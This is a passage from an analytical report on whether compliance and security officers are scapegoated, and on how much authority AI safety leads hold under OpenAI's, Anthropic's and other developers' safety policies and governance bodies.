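None of the three faced a penalty. They said little in public about their reasons, but given the timing, it is fair to infer that they feared answering for decisions they no longer controlled. Employees who stayed had more influence than their formal positions suggested. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, told Congress in February 2024 that Musk had told staff to give outside writers very wide access to the company's systems. Security employees limited that access, which helped Twitter comply with the FTC's order.

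### What the officers could have prevented

The table separates what each person did from the failure around them.

| Person | What it cost them | What they could have done | The chief executive's legal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Moore, HBOS | His job | Warn, which he did | None |
| Peter Cummings, HBOS | £500,000 and a lifetime ban | Slow his own division's lending | None |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | £81,620 | Withhold his assurance | None |
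| Anthony Wills, Bank of Beirut | £19,600 | Tell the regulator the truth | None |
| Thomas Haider, MoneyGram | $250,000 and a three-year ban | Close suspect outlets, if FinCEN was right | None |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber | Conviction, probation and $50,000 | Report the breach | None |
| Timothy Brown, SolarWinds | Two years as a defendant | Object to the website statement | None |

In the cases in the table, regulators and courts said that everyone they penalised had failed at something within their own control. The cases therefore give little support to the claim that the law punishes blameless officers.

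These cases give more support to a narrower complaint, that punishment stops below the top. Every chief executive in the table avoided a legal penalty, including some with far more power over the outcome than the officers below them. A fine can be fair to the officer who receives it even if the more powerful person goes unpunished. A record of good conduct protects a safety lead against unfair punishment, but it won't make a regulator pursue the chief executive.

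Officers who ignore wrongdoing are also fairly common. David counted nine British compliance officers whom regulators sanctioned between 2012 and 2016, with fines of up to £200,000 and often a ban. He thought this reasonable because the regulator had found a complete lack of appropriate care and skill in every case. The American broker regulator FINRA fined Arnold Feist $25,000 in 2022 and suspended him for two months because he had not learned how his firm's anti-money-laundering checks worked, according to Global Relay's *Regulators switch focus to CCOs*. In June that year the SEC barred another compliance chief, who had known about a problem for more than a year without doing enough to fix it, from compliance work for at least five years.

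American regulators published a message in which Samuel Lim, the former compliance chief of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, wrote of some customers, "They are here for crime". He agreed to pay $1.5 million. The chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, was punished more severely. He pleaded guilty in November 2023 to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, paid a $50 million fine and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

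### When chief executives do pay

British regulators have penalised several other chief executives. The FCA decided to fine Jes Staley, the former head of Barclays, £1.8 million and ban him from senior posts for recklessly approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (City AM, *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*). A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million. The FCA now wants to change its penalty rules to allow larger fines on individuals (Umesh 2026, *FCA seeks stronger powers to raise fines on individuals*).

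In August 2026 the FCA banned Paul Taylor, who had run Blue Horizon Asset Management, and fined him almost £500,000 for false claims in bids to buy a bank and a football club (Professional Adviser's *CEO banned and fined over fake claims* (2026)). In October it banned Jeffrey Dawkins, the former chief executive of Vector Wealth, and fined him nearly £270,000 over a £4 million mini-bond scandal (Brearley's *FCA bans former Vector Wealth CEO over £4m mini-bonds scandal* (2026)).

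Taylor and Staley were personally involved in the false statements, so the FCA did not have to trace a decision up through a large company. Demetrios Hadjigeorgiou, former chief executive of the fund manager SVS Securities, was punished for something closer to poor oversight. The FCA fined him £56,400 and banned him from senior management because he had failed to run the firm properly. He had also not challenged a charge that took 10% from customers who sold their bonds (International Adviser's *FCA fines and bans former SVS Securities CEO*). But SVS had only 879 retail customers. The chief executive of a bank the size of HBOS is much further from any single decision, which makes neglect harder to prove.

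The largest AI companies are more like HBOS than SVS in that respect, but their chief executives often approve major launches personally, which would leave clearer evidence.

American regulators have occasionally held a chief executive responsible for weak security. After hackers took data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, the FTC issued an order in 2023 that personally required the company's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, to set up a security programme at certain companies he runs in future. The FTC alleged, among other things, that he had never hired a senior executive to take charge of security.

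### How often British regulators act

The Senior Managers Regime, which gives named British managers written responsibilities, has produced few penalties. The figures below come from the FCA and exclude separate action by the PRA, such as Abarca's fine.

| Date | What the FCA counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Senior managers under investigation | 27 people |
| April 2022 | Senior managers under investigation | 47 people |
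| January 2022 to late 2024 | Closed cases against senior managers | 2 fines or public censures, 28 with no formal action |
| November 2024 to July 2025 | New cases against senior managers | 7, of which 3 were chief executives |
| 2016 to July 2025 | All investigations under the conduct rules | 98 investigations, 8 fines, 22 still open |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | Fines on individuals under any rules | 18, worth £7.0 million |

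The 2020 figures are the most useful for testing whether blame falls on compliance staff. The 27 people under investigation held 37 official functions between them, because some had more than one job. Ten of the functions were executive directorships, five were chief executive posts and five were compliance posts (FCA, 2020). The regulator withheld the number for any function with fewer than five cases. It was therefore investigating chief executives and compliance heads equally often, which counts against the idea that it pursues only compliance officers. But chief executives usually have far more power than compliance heads, so the two counts would differ if investigations closely tracked power.

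HSF Kramer (2024) calculated that 93% of the senior manager investigations closed since 2022 had ended without action. The FCA opened 12 such investigations in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in most of 2024. It then opened seven in nine months, and Ashurst suspects in *A View From The Exchange* that most of those managers work at smaller firms.

By July 2025 the FCA had fined eight people under the conduct rules and banned six of them (*Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper*, 2025). It was also imposing penalties that were still open to appeal. The FCA's *Information on enforcement investigations into senior managers* (2022) gives a total of 81,305 people holding senior manager functions in April 2022. Even if all eight people fined were senior managers, that is about one fine per 10,000 senior managers over nine years. Linklaters estimates that open investigations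 equal about 0.02% of the functions held.

The FCA's defenders can fairly reply that the regime mainly aims to change how managers behave, and fines are only one sign of that. In the same consultation, 89% of those who gave a view agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account, though several worried that so few penalties would weaken the deterrent. Companies reported more than 15,000 incidents of misconduct to the FCA in three years, but only 96 concerned senior leaders, according to McNulty's *Number of FCA complaints about bosses ‘suspiciously’ low*. Senior managers are a small minority of staff, so their share would be low anyway, but they also have the most influence over what a company chooses to report.

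In 2025/26, the FCA fined seven firms a total of £122 million and 18 individuals a total of £7.0 million. It does not break down the individual fines by job, so outsiders can't tell how many fell on compliance or risk staff. Two of the year's better-known fines went to former finance directors of Carillion, a construction company that collapsed in 2018 (Regulation Tomorrow's *Senior Managers*).

### Who loses their job

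Dismissal is a much more common penalty than a fine. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had named as responsible for false accounts between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement action, 93% had lost their jobs, and 28% faced criminal charges. The study cannot show whether the authorities chose the right people, because it covers only those they had already blamed.

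Top executives often lose their jobs after their company has to correct its published accounts. *The Reputational Penalty for Aggressive Accounting* (Desai, Hogan and Wilkins, 2006) found that 60% of such firms lost their chairman, chief executive or president within two years, compared with 35% of otherwise similar firms.

There is some direct evidence of scapegoating too. In *Power and Managerial Dismissal*, Boeker (1992) found that weak chief executives at American semiconductor companies tended to lose their jobs when performance fell, while powerful ones stayed and replaced the managers below them. Poor results differ from misconduct or an accident, but the same mechanism could apply. Several AI companies have founders with unusually strong control, and Boeker's evidence suggests their subordinates would be more exposed to dismissal.

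*The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (Banker and Feng, 2019) found that a breach caused by a flaw in the company's systems made the chief information officer about 72% more likely to leave. Breaches caused by fraud or by a colleague's mistake made no clear difference. Companies apparently distinguished between failures the officer could have prevented and those the officer could not. This is some of the best evidence against scapegoating, though a flaw in the systems may result from a budget that the officer had asked to increase.

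### What officers fear

Security officers worry about liability far more than the number of penalties would justify. In annual surveys by the security company Proofpoint, 62% of chief information security officers were concerned about personal liability in 2023 and 66% in 2024. In 2024, 72% also said they would not join a company that did not insure them against it. That same year, 70% of security leaders surveyed by BlackFog, another security company, said stories about colleagues facing personal liability had made them think worse of the job. Both companies sell products to these officers and benefit from publicity about risk, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

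SEC commissioner Hester Peirce warned in 2022 that fear of liability "for someone else's missteps" could deter excellent candidates from compliance jobs. The Global Relay article that reported her comment also described how a reputation for failure can follow an officer from one employer to the next.

The fear is more reasonable because an investigation can do harm even when it ends without a penalty. The 101 investigations of all kinds that the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 had lasted 62 months on average, according to Ashurst. A compliance consultant told City AM that the legal costs can exceed any eventual fine. An officer may lose a career during a five-year investigation, even if the regulator eventually clears them. Brown's case lasted about two years and ended without a penalty, but few security chiefs would say he escaped unharmed.

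Fear can also make officers behave in ways that help nobody. A minority of respondents to the FCA said managers might focus on protecting themselves instead of working together for customers. The New York lawyers who objected to heavier liability for compliance officers made a similar prediction.

### Why famous cases mislead

Most people know about officers' liability from a handful of unrepresentative cases. There is no scandal to report when an officer persuades a chief executive to cancel a dangerous project, or when the officer loses the argument but the project happens to cause no harm. Some dismissed officers sign confidentiality agreements, as Moore did before he decided to speak out. Journalists are also more interested in an officer who seems to have been treated unfairly than in one whom a regulator fined for not reading reports.

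To illustrate how large the distortion could be, suppose there are 1,000 serious failures, of which the officer could have prevented 800.

| | Failures | Officers punished | Cases in the national press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer could have prevented it | 800 | 16 | 4 |
| Officer could not have prevented it | 200 | 8 | 6 |

Officers who lacked the power to prevent a failure were punished twice as often as those who had it, at 4% compared with 2%. They made up a third of the 24 punished officers, although press coverage would suggest 60%. Because most of the punished officers had the power to prevent the failure, someone who looked only at that group might decide that the system was fair. The difference in punishment rates appears only when the comparison includes the 976 officers who escaped punishment.

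The earlier table has the same problem. It includes those seven people because somebody wrote about them at length, and most became famous partly because the chief executive was not punished. A list of punished chief executives, such as Zhao and Staley, would give the opposite impression.

### The data that would settle it

A fair study would begin with a list of failures, chosen without knowing who had been punished. The SEC has required American public companies since December 2023 to disclose serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. British regulators publish the penalties they impose on financial firms, but the FCA fined only seven firms in 2025/26, so a researcher would need many years of cases.

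For each failure, the researcher would then have to establish what the officer could decide, what they recommended, who overruled them and whether they told regulators the truth. The outcomes would include fines, dismissal, lost pay and the next job, for both the officer and the chief executive. *When Harry Fired Sally* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2022) used a similar method to study gender bias. It compared American financial advisers who had committed misconduct and found that women were 20% more likely than men to lose their jobs afterwards.

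A study of scapegoating would compare officers who could block a decision with officers who could only advise. If the advisers lost their jobs at least as often after similar failures, that would support the claim. If the true dismissal rates were 45% for advisers and 30% for officers who could block, a researcher would need about 160 officers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Eight fines in nine years are far too few for such a comparison, so dismissals would be the better measure.

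An officer's formal power would be fairly easy to record in Britain, since regulators already hold statements of responsibilities for senior managers. Finding out whether the officer's objections ever changed anything is much harder, because that evidence is in emails and minutes that companies rarely publish. Regulators see those documents when they investigate, so they could publish anonymous figures on how often officers in closed cases had objected, how often they were overruled, and how often the officer or the person who overruled them was penalised. There are so few cases each year that regulators might have to combine several years to keep people from being identified.

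## Decision rights written into AI companies' safety policies

British regulators hold a written statement of what each senior banker is responsible for. Nobody keeps such a record for AI safety leads, and the nearest substitute is the safety policy that each company writes for itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists accountability among the features these policies share. It describes accountability as an intention to set up internal and external oversight. A company could do this while giving its safety lead any level of authority, from advice to final approval, so the detailed wording of its policy matters.

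### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of these needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

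Before a release, staff compile a report on what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

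Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which an appendix defines as the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". In the invented launch, the group could find on Thursday that the safeguards against the toxin flaw were too weak, and the chief executive could still launch on Tuesday. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards are sufficient, but the chief executive may disagree with the group about what is sufficient.

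Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. Leadership could decline to reappoint a member who often advised against launches, without having to give a reason. The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Deciding that it does would bring the model into the testing process but would not stop its release.

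The framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, doesn't mention the head of preparedness. It therefore gives no decision rights to the role that OpenAI advertised as "directly responsible" for the tests.

OpenAI promises to keep records that would help a safety lead who was overruled. It documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Colleagues could therefore find out about an override. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying the model, but it may redact them.

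### The committee that can halt a release

The strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive, the board's Safety and Security Committee, lies outside the framework. The board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four leaders (OpenAI, 2024). He was still a member when Zico Kolter, who directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department, joined that summer, as OpenAI announced. Altman left in September 2024, and Kolter became chair.

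The committee gained its present powers when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied before this could happen, and they obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring from two advocacy groups, goes through them clause by clause:

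- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require OpenAI to reduce risks, up to halting the release of a model.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe its meetings.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests.

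This gives the committee at least the right to block. It may have more, because the agreements also describe a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. If OpenAI needs the committee's approval for each release, the committee has the strongest decision right, and a model waits until it agrees. If the committee can only intervene, it has to learn of a problem in time. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which right the committee has. Kolter has testified that the committee has formally asked for delays, so its power is more than theoretical.

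A committee that can block a launch still needs somebody to tell it that the launch is dangerous. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. In court, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit staff and resources for free, which makes the nonprofit dependent on the company it oversees.

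Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring. The lack of public evidence that the committee has staff doesn't prove it has none, and OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing how many people work for the committee. Without staff, the committee would learn about a model mainly from the chief executive or from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive appoints.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

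In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He has the experience to question test results himself. He led OpenAI's alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center and evaluated models for the US government. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so he has helped to oversee both companies.

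His appointment appears to meet one of the attorneys general's conditions, which gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Every director except Kolter had sat on both boards, and Not For Private Gain complained that the two who joined in July 2026 also sat on both. Those two also run companies that are OpenAI customers.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's own work does not yet meet that standard well, because outsiders cannot see most of it.

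Christiano kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal addresses the conflict of interest in his government role and leaves him free to act on the committee. He has one vote there and none on OpenAI's board, so he can strengthen a case for stopping a launch but needs directors to agree.

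### What OpenAI's legal framework leaves out

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts. California can penalize a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, while breaking a voluntary policy such as the Preparedness Framework carries no penalty of its own.

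Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* omits or softens several commitments. The table shows how each change affects the people who might want to stop a model.

| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Effect on a safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards | No such halt | Loses a rule to point to during training |
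| The Safety Advisory Group judges thresholds and safeguards | The group's recommendations inform the decision "as available and appropriate" | Has a weaker claim to be heard |
| Outside testing where it is warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Is less likely to have independent support |
| Applies to significant models used only inside the company | Applies to external releases, and to internal use only in some cases | Has less say before a release |

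Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version. That is fair for these commitments, but it covers a wider range of harms. The Frontier Governance Framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the older framework's. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control. A safety lead could raise more kinds of danger under it but would have fewer formal ways to act on them.

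OpenAI also promises in this framework not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigation. But the framework does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Its section on responsibility makes two companies responsible, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Courts would have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix enforceable under California law. Even if it is enforceable, the appendix gives the final decision to the chief executive.

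OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has the same problem as an individual safety lead. It is legally the provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU, and its directors oversee the models' risks there, but the framework describes no procedure for them to refuse a launch that the American leadership has approved. They presumably have some power under Irish company law, but using it would mean defying the parent company.

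The head of preparedness is one of seven people or groups who may propose changes to this document. The legal department oversees the process.

### Anthropic's joint decision

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy gave its safety lead joint authority with the chief executive over some safety decisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to maintain the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. After a new model was tested, the chief executive and the officer jointly made the "ultimate determination" of whether it had stayed below a dangerous threshold and decided whether its safeguards were adequate. If they chose to proceed under the existing safeguards, they first had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

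The officer's duties in that version included:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to train or deploy models
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
- overseeing how the company carried out the policy, including whether the work had enough resources
- receiving reports of breaches, and promptly telling the board about any that posed a material risk
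- interpreting the policy where its meaning was unclear

Anthropic normally ran its full tests only on models that were "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested, meaning a fourfold increase in a measure of effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. The officer could also order the full tests, at their own discretion, for a model that met neither threshold. Since testing takes time, this could work as a right to delay.

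The policy had no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Suppose the officer in the invented case wants two more weeks and the chief executive does not. If the determination needs both of them, the officer can block the launch by withholding agreement. If the chief executive's view prevails, the officer can only advise. The officer's duty to approve deployment decisions supports the first reading, but the second may be closer to what would happen, because the officer works for the chief executive.

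If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. A similar default for disagreements between the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have made the officer's authority clear by blocking a launch until both agreed. Without one, a disagreement would have gone to the board if the officer chose to take it there.

### What changed in version 3

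Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was a comprehensive rewrite of the earlier policy, which put each model through capability tests, a safeguards assessment and a decision, and included a section on restricting deployment and further training. The new version centers on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models.

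This changes the officer's job. Under the old policy, the officer could tell colleagues that a rule forbade the next step. Version 3 requires the company to stop in fewer cases, so the officer more often has to argue from the evidence that stopping is wise. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it can still pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. That decision is the company's, and the chief executive is better placed to make it than the officer.

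Williams and Freund describe the officer's role under version 3.0 only briefly and do not establish whether the officer must still approve each launch. Version 3.0 also makes that question harder to frame, because a report on the combined risk from many models is different from permission to release one of them. Anthropic has since refined how it updates its assessment between reports when the risk from an individual model changes. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has the same main parts as version 3.0.

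Staff have gained clearer ways to raise concerns. Under version 2.2, they could anonymously notify the officer of possible breaches. Anthropic (2026) reports that it updated its policy on noncompliance reports and retaliation in February and published the update in March, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The extra channels matter most when the complaint concerns the officer. They also help the officer, who is less likely to miss a breach and be blamed for it when hundreds of colleagues are watching for breaches.

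### The powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's outside check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works differently from OpenAI's. It began in 2023 with five trustees chosen for their experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic designed it so that the trustees would have no financial interest in the company and could elect a growing share of its directors, which is now a majority.

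Version 3.2 of the safety policy, from April 2026, gave the trustees three further rights. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report, they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company has to brief them regularly. The right to approve reviewers is the most valuable, because without it the company could choose lenient ones.

None of these rights stops a launch. A trustee who thought a model too dangerous could ask for a review, but it might finish after the release date. The Trust's greatest power is to change the board, which could then overrule or replace the chief executive, but this would take time and throw the whole company into crisis. OpenAI's committee can halt one model and leave everything else in place, so it is more practical for a dispute over a launch. The Trust may have more influence over who runs the company in the long term, though.

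Under these arrangements, an Anthropic safety lead can escalate a dispute, but nobody outside management has an express power to hold back a single model within six days. The board could do so if the directors met quickly and the safety lead could take the dispute to them.

### When the safety lead is a founder

The two people known to have served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer are both co-founders of the company. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Anthropic's public page on its Responsible Scaling Policy lists every revision up to May 2026 but does not name the officer, so readers cannot confirm from it that Kaplan still holds the post. The company ought to publish the name, since the purpose of the job is accountability.

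A co-founder is much harder to remove as officer than an employee, because the chief executive would be in conflict with a partner who helped build the company. A founder who owns many shares may also have votes that the chief executive needs.

Owning shares also gives a safety lead a reason to launch. Suppose a two-week delay would lower the company's value by 0.1%. A founder with $2 billion in shares would lose $2 million, while a salaried safety lead with $1 million in shares would lose only $1,000.

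A disaster could cost the founder far more, however. If the delay removes a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the company's value, it saves the founder $10 million on average, five times what it costs. An owner therefore has good financial reasons to prevent accidents that would ruin the company. But ownership gives no financial reason to delay a launch over harms that fall mostly on strangers and don't affect the share price, and the delay would still cost the owner money.

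Independence depends on relationships and beliefs as well as money. A co-founder shares the chief executive's history and friends, and probably many of the same beliefs about why the company should exist. The bank risk officers who ended up encouraging risky derivatives had plenty of standing, but they saw their job the way the traders did. Although a founder should not be the only check, I would still prefer a founder with a real say to an independent outsider who can only send memos, because an objection with no power behind it rarely changes a launch.

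When Kaplan took over, Anthropic also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work. This split could give a founder the authority and an employee the daily responsibility, and the employee would be easier to blame if a test went wrong.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Several other large developers published frameworks in 2025. Three of them described who approves risky models, and did so by committee or rank.

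The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigned approval of the response to a dangerous capability to corporate governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A council can be more independent than one employee, but it also makes it harder to identify who was responsible, the problem British MPs found in the banks.

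Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and may ask for more tests, require further mitigation or approve the release. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) is clearer about who decides. Staff make a recommendation, and the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. This gives the decision to governance executives rather than the head of the business. Their independence depends on whom they report to and how the company pays them.

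xAI took the opposite approach in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) and concentrated on owners. It intended to designate a "risk owner" for each main area, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, with responsibility for reducing that risk. This resembles the British regime's prescribed responsibilities. But a risk owner with no power to hold back a model would be in exactly the position of the overruled safety lead, only with a smaller area to answer for.

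### OpenAI and Anthropic compared

The table puts OpenAI's arrangement next to Anthropic's 2025 text, the version that gave its officer an express share in the final decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, using tests that the head of preparedness oversees | Staff and outside experts who comment on the test reports |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together |
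| Who can reverse the decision | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | The board |
| Who can remove the safety lead | Management, since the post is at-will | Management, with no special safeguard in the policy |
| Safety lead's place on the ladder | Advise | Final approval if both must agree, otherwise advise |

OpenAI has an outside committee with express power to halt a launch, but its safety lead has almost no such power. In 2025, Anthropic gave its safety lead a share in the launch decision, but its Trust had no comparable power over individual releases. A safety lead with Anthropic's 2025 powers and a committee like OpenAI's would be much harder to overrule than one at either company.

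### Rules that management can rewrite

A decision right is weaker if the person it restrains can remove it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and its recommendation follows the ordinary process, which ends with the chief executive. Material changes to the newer Frontier Governance Framework go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of the update. Unless the committee's unpublished contract gives it more power, it can only comment on those changes.

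Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy had a stricter process for changes. The chief executive and the officer proposed them, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Trust. The company nevertheless issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as the Trust's rights over outside reviewers, and others were technical.

Companies can loosen a safety rule for sensible reasons. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing, probably correctly, that rushed tests were worse tests. Yet an officer who wanted to insist on the old deadline would no longer have had the policy's support, and a company could change a rule in the same way for worse reasons.

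OpenAI is rewriting its main framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company announced in August that the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. By then the framework was overdue for the annual review OpenAI had promised, and it still described the company as it was before the restructuring. It does not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

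The delay affected the framework's strictest rule, which required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached a Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, while the April 2025 version of the framework was still in force. OpenAI described new safeguards for Astra, but it was designing them for a model it already had. A safety lead in that position has to negotiate over standards that the company had meant to set in advance.

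The next version could give safety leads more power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Much would depend on who has to accept the documents. If training cannot continue without the safety lead's signature, the lead gains final approval at a much earlier stage. If the lead only compiles the documents and the chief executive accepts them, the lead's name is on more documents but the lead has no more power than before.

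The halting power from the restructuring is harder to remove, because OpenAI agreed to it with two attorneys general. Both must also get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain fundamental changes, such as a change of control. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive the offering. Anthropic's Trust has no end date, but shareholders' documents can be amended too. Under the original 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

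### Posts without protection from removal

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks has an equivalent of James Lam's rule for banks, under which the chief executive needs the risk committee's consent to dismiss the chief risk officer. The company can dismiss its head of preparedness at will, and the Safety and Security Committee has no stated role in choosing a successor. Leadership must provide resources for the framework, but OpenAI sets no minimum, so management can also weaken the post by reorganising the people who work for it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Either way, the framework would not have required the committee's consent to disband the team.

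In 2025, Anthropic promised to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, but this does not protect the person who holds it. The company could replace a stubborn officer with a compliant one without breaking that promise. Its rules against retaliation protect people who report breaches of its safety policy. An officer who refuses to approve a launch is using a power under the policy and may not be reporting a breach, so the company could argue that those rules do not apply.

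Kolter and Christiano are better protected than any employee, because the chief executive alone cannot dismiss a director of the nonprofit. But they oversee safety part-time and rely on tests run by people the chief executive can replace.

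## What happened when safety leads and company plans diverged

AI companies can move or replace their safety leads almost at will, so a written policy shows only part of a lead's real power. The rest becomes clear when the lead disagrees with the company's plans. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, where several staff have publicly criticized the company as they left, directors have testified in a lawsuit, and state attorneys general have demanded documents. Other companies may have had similar disputes that never became public.

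### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

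OpenAI then dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

Leike could cite OpenAI's promise of computing power but had no way to enforce it. OpenAI could fairly have said that it still had three years to deliver, although dissolving the team made that argument irrelevant. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI held in mid-2023 would be only 2% of the total once the company had ten times as much.

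To decide who is in charge, South Korean judges look for the person who makes the final decisions on staff and budget. Leike did not meet that test for the work he led.

### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI has had three heads of preparedness since it created the post in late 2023, and none held it for a full year.

| Head of preparedness | Period | Next job at OpenAI | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|
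| Aleksander Mądry | Late 2023 to July 2024 | Research on AI reasoning | He would still work on safety |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | July 2024 to spring 2025 | Intern on a healthcare team | He was excited about other areas |
| Nobody | Spring 2025 to February 2026 | | Several teams shared the work |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Research on AI that improves itself | The preparedness team still exists |

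Mądry's move is the one that most suggests a loss of influence. An anonymous former senior employee told Obsolete that, for a time, nobody else in a safety role at OpenAI had been "empowered at all", but did not describe any decision that Mądry had tried to stop.

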